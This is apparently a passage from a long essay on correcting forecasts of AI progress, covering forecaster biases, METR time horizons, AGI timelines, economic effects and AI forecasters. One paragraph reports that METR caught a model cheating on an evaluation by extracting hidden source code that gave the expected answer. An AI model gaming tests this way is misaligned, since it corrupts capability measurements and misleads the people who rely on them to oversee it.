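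People acted as if the persistence were 0.45 when it was 0, and 0.85 when it was 0.6. They judged it correctly only when it was 1. When the persistence was 0, the best forecast after a 40 was 0, but participants' forecasts were on average about 18 higher than after a 0. A separate test with MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science found the same error, and telling them what type of process they were forecasting made no difference.

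The error was larger for forecasts further ahead. Afrouzi and colleagues think that people use the latest number as a clue to the long-run average, and a mistake about that average doesn't fade at longer horizons. The error shrank when the researchers drew a red line at zero, or made people click on the value from ten rounds earlier before answering.

In the experiment, forecasts stayed too close to the latest number, so people expected too little change from the present. When the number is a growth rate, the same habit makes people expect too large an economy after a boom, as Halperin and Mazlish's forecasters did. People in the experiment treated a persistence of 0.2 as if it were 0.62. If growth had a persistence of 0.2, normally ran at 2% and had just reached 6%, the best forecast for next year would be 2.8%, but they would forecast about 4.5%. Near-term forecasts can err the other way.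 Afrouzi and colleagues found that analysts forecasting the next quarter's sales reacted too little to news for most companies.

A large change in a long-range forecast after one striking result suggests this error but doesn't prove it. Forecasts for FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey rose sharply when OpenAI announced o3, and the later forecasts were closer to the outcome. One check is whether the forecaster has looked at the long record or only at the last few months.

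### The same chance for any period

Some people may give much the same probability whatever period a question covers. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, and someone who thinks it "possible but unlikely" always says 15%. The true chance rises to 19% over two years, 41% over five and 65% over ten, so 15% is too high for one year and far too low for five. This person's forecasts would fit Amara's pattern even though they have no opinion about how fast the world changes.

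The 15% forecast is about right at a year and a half. For an event with a 1% chance each year, 15% would be too high for the first sixteen years. So when overprediction turns into underprediction depends on how likely the change is each year, which may be one reason Gates and Ridley disagree about ten-year forecasts.

You can easily test a forecaster for this by asking about the same event over one year and over five. Someone who answers 15% both times implies that the event can't happen in years two to five. If the yearly risk is constant, 15% over one year means 56% over five. The test shows that the two answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

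Real forecasters do better than this. Tetlock's long-range forecasters gave nuclear changes an average probability of about 4% over five years and 18% over 25, almost exactly what a constant risk implies. Their average for border changes rose from about 7% to 20%, while a constant risk implies 30%. But the share of borders that changed also grew more slowly than a constant risk implies, from 10% to 23%, probably because the least stable borders changed early. A forecast that rises slowly with the horizon can therefore be right if the most fragile cases tend to change first.

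### Wanting to be noticed

A prediction that everything will stay much the same gets little attention, so people who want an audience or investors have a reason to predict large changes soon. The failed predictions on the AI Forecast Ledger are only weak evidence of this, because the site selects attention-grabbing predictions.

Questions drawn from the news can mislead even people who gain nothing from a particular answer. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* gives the example of a tournament question about whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for president of France before 10 April 2012. Few candidates who get that far in a race drop out.

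Incentives can also make forecasts too cautious. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI company leaders. His forecasts turned out too low, and a researcher who fears the same accusation has a reason to make even lower ones.

A forecaster's incentives are a reason to ask whether the forecaster has given a range or a probability, and whether they would bet on the forecast, but the incentives don't show that the forecast is wrong.

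### Betting on the status quo

The economist Bryan Caplan often bets in public, and until 2023 he had never lost. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett counts 24 wins in a row. Caplan explains in *Why I Think I Win My Bets* that he starts with long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction, and looks for opponents who say that this time is different. In 2013, for example, he bet that American unemployment would fall below 5% by 2033, when others thought the Great Recession had changed the economy for good. In Bet On It's *Where Superforecasters Start*, he adds that most people would forecast better if they ignored the news and relied only on base rates, meaning how often similar events happen.

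That is good advice for anyone who overreacts to the latest figure, but the record of wins is weaker evidence for it than it looks. When Caplan reached 20 wins, Econlib compared this to calling 20 coin tosses in a row, at odds of about a million to one. But if he picks opponents who expect upheavals that really have a 5% chance, he would win 24 bets in a row about 29% of the time. Readers commenting on *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* pointed out that he bets on the status quo when it is very likely to hold, and that nobody knows how many bets he has turned down.

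Some wins also hid large changes. Caplan bet in 2008 that no major country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but, as a reader of Bet On It noted, officially left only 30 days after Caplan won. After his 21st win, Caplan admitted on Econlib that his judgment had not let him foresee the pandemic.

In January 2023 Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of his economics exams. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

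Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, when 60 was enough for an A, and would have come fourth in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He didn't concede, and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. To check whether GPT-4 had seen the answers in training, he then gave it an exam for a new course, and it got the top score.

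One commenter on the original bet pointed out that someone who always says no will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. Caplan's 95% was also a figure for new technologies in general (the no-change baseline), when he could have asked how fast language models had been improving on tests (the trend baseline). People who study AI for a living have confused the two as well. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu also bet on slow AI progress, and one of them said in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he had not realised past trends implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot. In 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet against AI over whether it could write a paper worthy of a leading mathematics journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

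A forecast probably has this fault if it rests on a base rate for a broad category and doesn't mention the recent trend of the quantity itself. Caplan still bets on the status quo. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output soars or collapses by the end of 2044. The exam results don't show that Caplan will lose this bet, since AI's effect on output has so far lagged behind its test scores.

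### Halfway between two trends

When a trend breaks, forecasters have to decide whether the new pace will last. Todd's other explanation for his misses is that he often predicted a pace between AI's old one and its new one. He also says he gave too little weight to the chance of a further acceleration.

A forecast halfway between an old trend and a recent one isn't biased in itself. Suppose a measure used to double once a year, has recently been doubling three times a year, and is equally likely to do either next year. It will grow either twofold or eightfold, and a forecast of fourfold growth is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. That forecast is sure to be wrong, but over many unrelated cases such forecasts would be too high as often as too low. A narrow range around fourfold would be a mistake, because the range has to include both twofold and eightfold.

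Economists face the same problem when they try to separate a lasting trend from a temporary boom. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Expectation and Confusion*, show that even fully rational forecasters would confuse the two, because each month's figures contain both. They also cite studies in which individual forecasters overreact to news while the group's average reacts too little. This can happen when only some of the group see the news. If three forecasters out of ten get news that justifies raising a forecast by 3 points, and each raises it by 4, the group's average rises by only 1.2. The group's median may not move at all, so a panel can be slow to recognise a new trend even when its best-informed members overreact to it.

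New data should settle the matter fairly quickly. In the example, the measure would grow by 26% in four months on the slower trend and double on the faster one. After eight months, it would have grown 1.6-fold on the slower trend and fourfold on the faster one. A forecaster who is still halfway between the two trends by then is reacting too slowly. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

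## Adjusting a current AI forecast

Past errors can help to correct a current AI forecast, but only if similar forecasters made them about a similar quantity. The errors that climate modellers made about solar power are a poor guide to a panel's forecast of AI revenue. A correction takes seven steps:

1. Name the quantity, including who will measure it and how.
2. Decide whether it grows by compounding, happens once, or waits on institutions.
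3. Find out how well that kind of forecaster has predicted that kind of quantity.
4. Work out the no-change baseline and the trend baseline.
5. Move the median.
6. Widen the range.
7. Check whether the forecaster already knew about the surprise you are correcting for.

Revenue, computing power and METR time horizons compound, so it makes sense to measure forecast errors in doublings. If forecasters have had a pace ratio of 1.5 for such a quantity, meaning it went through 1.5 times as many doublings as they predicted, their next forecast of when it will reach a given level should move earlier by a third of the predicted wait.

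For a one-time event such as a mathematical proof, the number to adjust is its probability. If the event has a constant rate of occurrence and a probability *p* of happening before a deadline, multiplying that rate by *r* raises the probability to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Doubling the rate would have raised that to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

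AI's effects on economic growth and employment, and the spread of driverless taxis, depend on how quickly firms reorganise, regulators give permission and customers come to trust the product. Better test scores don't remove these delays, so a surprise about what AI can do is a weaker reason to change forecasts of these outcomes.

The last step prevents double counting. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier three times in 2026, after a burst of progress that other forecasters missed. Moving those dates earlier again because of that miss would correct for it twice.

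### An eight-hour METR time horizon

In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected AI to reach an 80% METR time horizon of eight hours in 2030. Time horizons grow exponentially, and the panel had already underpredicted benchmark results, so there was reason to suspect that 2030 was too late.

The best result on 8 May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the no-change baseline keeps it there. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. METR time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and about every four months more recently. At those rates, the trend baseline reaches eight hours between October 2026 and March 2027.

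The experts' forecast of eight hours in 2030 fits badly with their forecast for the end of the survey year. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and they expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is one doubling every seven months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings. If that took until the start of 2030, each doubling would take about 29 months, so progress would have to slow to a quarter of its speed almost at once. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in 2028, which requires a much milder slowdown.

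Measurement error can't explain the gap, because a large error in the horizon produces only a small error in the date. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, which take five to eight months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found errors of similar size. Reasonable changes to the statistical model could as much as double recent 80% horizons, and the choice of tasks often changes horizons by a factor of two in either direction.

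Some doublings of the AI time horizon are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and a trend that includes the easy stretch could overstate how fast progress will be afterwards. But progress did not slow down after that stretch. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, according to the forum post *tdko's shortform*, and the record doubled 2.9 times in the following nine months.

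Measurements became patchy after May. METR's page showed no logged update between 8 May and 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. One reason is that the tests were becoming too easy for the models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought the advance was roughly on trend.

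Later in June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it is 80%, AI is well past the eight-hour mark.

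If the success rate is 50%, the answer is less clear. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths, and the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the steepness of the curve. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, so its β was about 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6's horizons were 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, so its β was about 0.6. At these slopes, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would mean a horizon of roughly four to seven hours at 80%.

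The 2030 forecast was therefore almost certainly years too late. As of December 2026, a sensible median is within a few months of the present, and AI may already have reached the threshold. The range should extend to about the end of 2027, in case METR's longer tasks or the way it handles cheating lower the scores.

### Artificial general intelligence

The same panel gave a median year of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running the system can cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecast date is the year in which more than half of the panelists agree that such a system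 exists.

These years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions. Quoting 2050 as the panel's even-odds date makes its forecast look about seven years earlier than it was.

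A simple correction is to halve the predicted time until AGI, which moves a forecast of 2050 to 2038. This assumes that progress will be twice as fast as expected until AGI arrives. The table shows what happens if the faster pace lasts for only part of that time.

| Pace compared with the panel's forecast | Median year, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Year with an even chance overall |
|---|---|---|
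| As forecast | 2050 | 2057 |
| Twice as fast for four years | 2046 | 2053 |
| Twice as fast for ten years | 2040 | 2047 |
| Twice as fast throughout | 2038 | 2041 or 2042 |

The record of AI forecasts covers horizons of about one to four years, so on its own it supports something like the second row. Even over those years, a pace ratio of 2 is at the high end for quantities that compound. For AI companies' revenue, the ratio was between 1.3 and 1.7 in the AI Digest survey, and about 1.7 for the panel's superforecasters over the first eight months of 2026. The errors in mathematics were far larger, but answers are easier to check automatically in mathematics than in most subjects.

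The definition of AGI is a reason to adjust the forecast in the other direction, because "every" occupation includes those where AI improves slowest. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but badly where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

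There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day's professional work, because METR's tasks have clear criteria for success and suit a new hire or contractor who knows nothing about the project.

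AI research could be the exception that speeds up everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company is on course to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI expects the pace of research to increase less than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

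### Shift, discount or widen

The best argument for shifting AI forecasts earlier is that even the trend baseline has sometimes been too slow. One group measured how long a task AI can do without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the new model between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The model therefore roughly reached the end-of-decade forecast within months, though the estimate is imprecise because the model had nearly exhausted the test.

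People who would discount bold forecasts reply that benchmarks are the wrong thing to extrapolate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extending METR's measure with scores from Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's own staff (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October.

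The gap is real, but the multiples exaggerate it. The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement, and the ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both sides. An 80% standard is also harsh for real work, where some requests are impossible or badly explained. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Staff probably also delegate harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. The results look much better at a lower standard. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegate to them (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), though they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised area.

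Naam's data are a good reason not to treat METR time horizons as a forecast of automation. But the time horizons themselves have kept to their trend or risen faster, so the data are a poor reason to discount forecasts of them. Similarly, company leaders' forecasts of benchmark scores need less discounting than their forecasts of AI's effect on the economy.

A more cautious response is to keep the median and widen the range. Forecasters have predicted too little AI progress in only two or three independent cases, which is thin evidence about the direction of the next error. Evidence of overconfidence is easier to find, and overconfidence calls for a wider range whichever direction the next error takes. For example, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his personal website to forecast AI's progress and concluded that most of them were probably overconfident.

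Widening a forecast's range can raise near-term probabilities substantially, even if the median stays the same. The panel's answers on AGI closely fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of waiting time, with a median wait of 31 years. On that curve, the chance of AGI by 2035 is about 12%. Halving the wait, a drastic shift, raises that chance to about 30%. Keeping the median at 2057 and making the curve 50% wider raises it to about 21%, and moves the year by which the chance reaches 80% from 2100 to about 2140. For someone mainly concerned with the next ten years, widening therefore has about half the effect of the drastic shift, and it doesn't require knowing whether the forecast is too early or too late.

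For AGI, combining a faster pace with a wider range seems best. The evidence for a faster pace is strong for the next few years and weak after that, so assuming about ten fast years is reasonable. That puts even odds at about 2047. Stretching the range by a quarter then gives a 20% chance by about 2033 and roughly a 25% chance by 2035. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI had solved any Millennium problem, so its forecast can't reflect that surprise. If a later round of the panel gives an earlier date, this correction should shrink accordingly.

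Forecast errors alone, such as experts' wrong predictions about FrontierMath, don't justify a larger adjustment. Someone should expect AGI much earlier than 2047 if they have good reasons to think that AI will soon automate its own research.

### Economic effects

It would be a mistake to apply the AGI correction to an economist's forecast that AI will add half a percentage point a year to American economic growth through 2030. Forecasters who expected no large effects on growth or employment by late 2026 were right, and long-range growth forecasts have sometimes been too high, as they were for Japan.

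The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will have its effects only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and expect its economic effects to take decades. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks.

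The trend baseline for the economist's forecast depends on whether one assumes linear or exponential growth in AI use. AI assisted with about 4.1% of American work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% a year later. If the share keeps rising by 1.6 points a year, it will reach about 14% by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach about 30%. If AI makes the assisted work 25% faster, as assumed earlier, the increase in AI-assisted hours would add about 2% to output over five years in the slower case (0.4 percentage points a year) and 6% in the faster one (1.2 points a year).

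The economist's half a point is near the bottom of that range, which is a reason to extend the upper end of the forecast but not a strong reason to move the median. Both ends of the range depend on an assumed 25% and on a starting share that researchers estimate at anywhere from 1.6% to 6.6%. If the true starting share was 5.7% or more, AI use at work didn't grow that year.

Surprises about AI capability matter more for unlikely outcomes than for the most likely one. Suppose the economist thinks that growth will be 2% a year without an AI boom and 5% with one, and gives the boom a 15% chance. The probability-weighted average is 2.45%. If faster AI progress raises the chance of a boom to 25%, the average rises to 2.75%, but the most likely outcome is still 2%. A government planning its budget could reasonably use the 2% and still prepare for the boom.

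This would change if AI could do whole jobs without customers having to reorganise much. Institutions would still delay its use in medicine or law, but a company could buy the work. The signs would be a faster rise in AI's share of work hours and measurable gains in output per hour. A year of either would be better evidence than another record benchmark score.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now do much of this work. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones.

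ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions generated from data series and questions taken from prediction platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The margins of error also overlap heavily, which fits parity better than AI superiority.

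These results cover only short horizons. A new system appears on the main ranking 50 days after its developers submit it, and on a preliminary one after about ten days. Nobody has scored an AI forecaster over five or ten years, because none of today's systems is that old. Testing a model on questions from 2015 doesn't solve this, since its training data probably contain the answers.

AI forecasters have been no better than people at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and it solved one in September. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to are not convinced the underestimation is systematic, and a 5% event will sometimes happen. But an AI forecaster that relies on the same base rates as superforecasters will tend to share their errors,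 so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

AI forecasters are more useful for checking a forecast's logic. They can easily answer the same question for each year from 2027 to 2050, which would expose inconsistencies like the one between the experts' forecasts of 3.4 hours and 2030. They may also help to separate causes. Alexander notes that covering every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions would take 1,024 forecasts, which is impractical for people but practical for AI.

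AI systems are still weak at such conditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. It is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can replay the same position many times, change one thing, and see the outcome each time.
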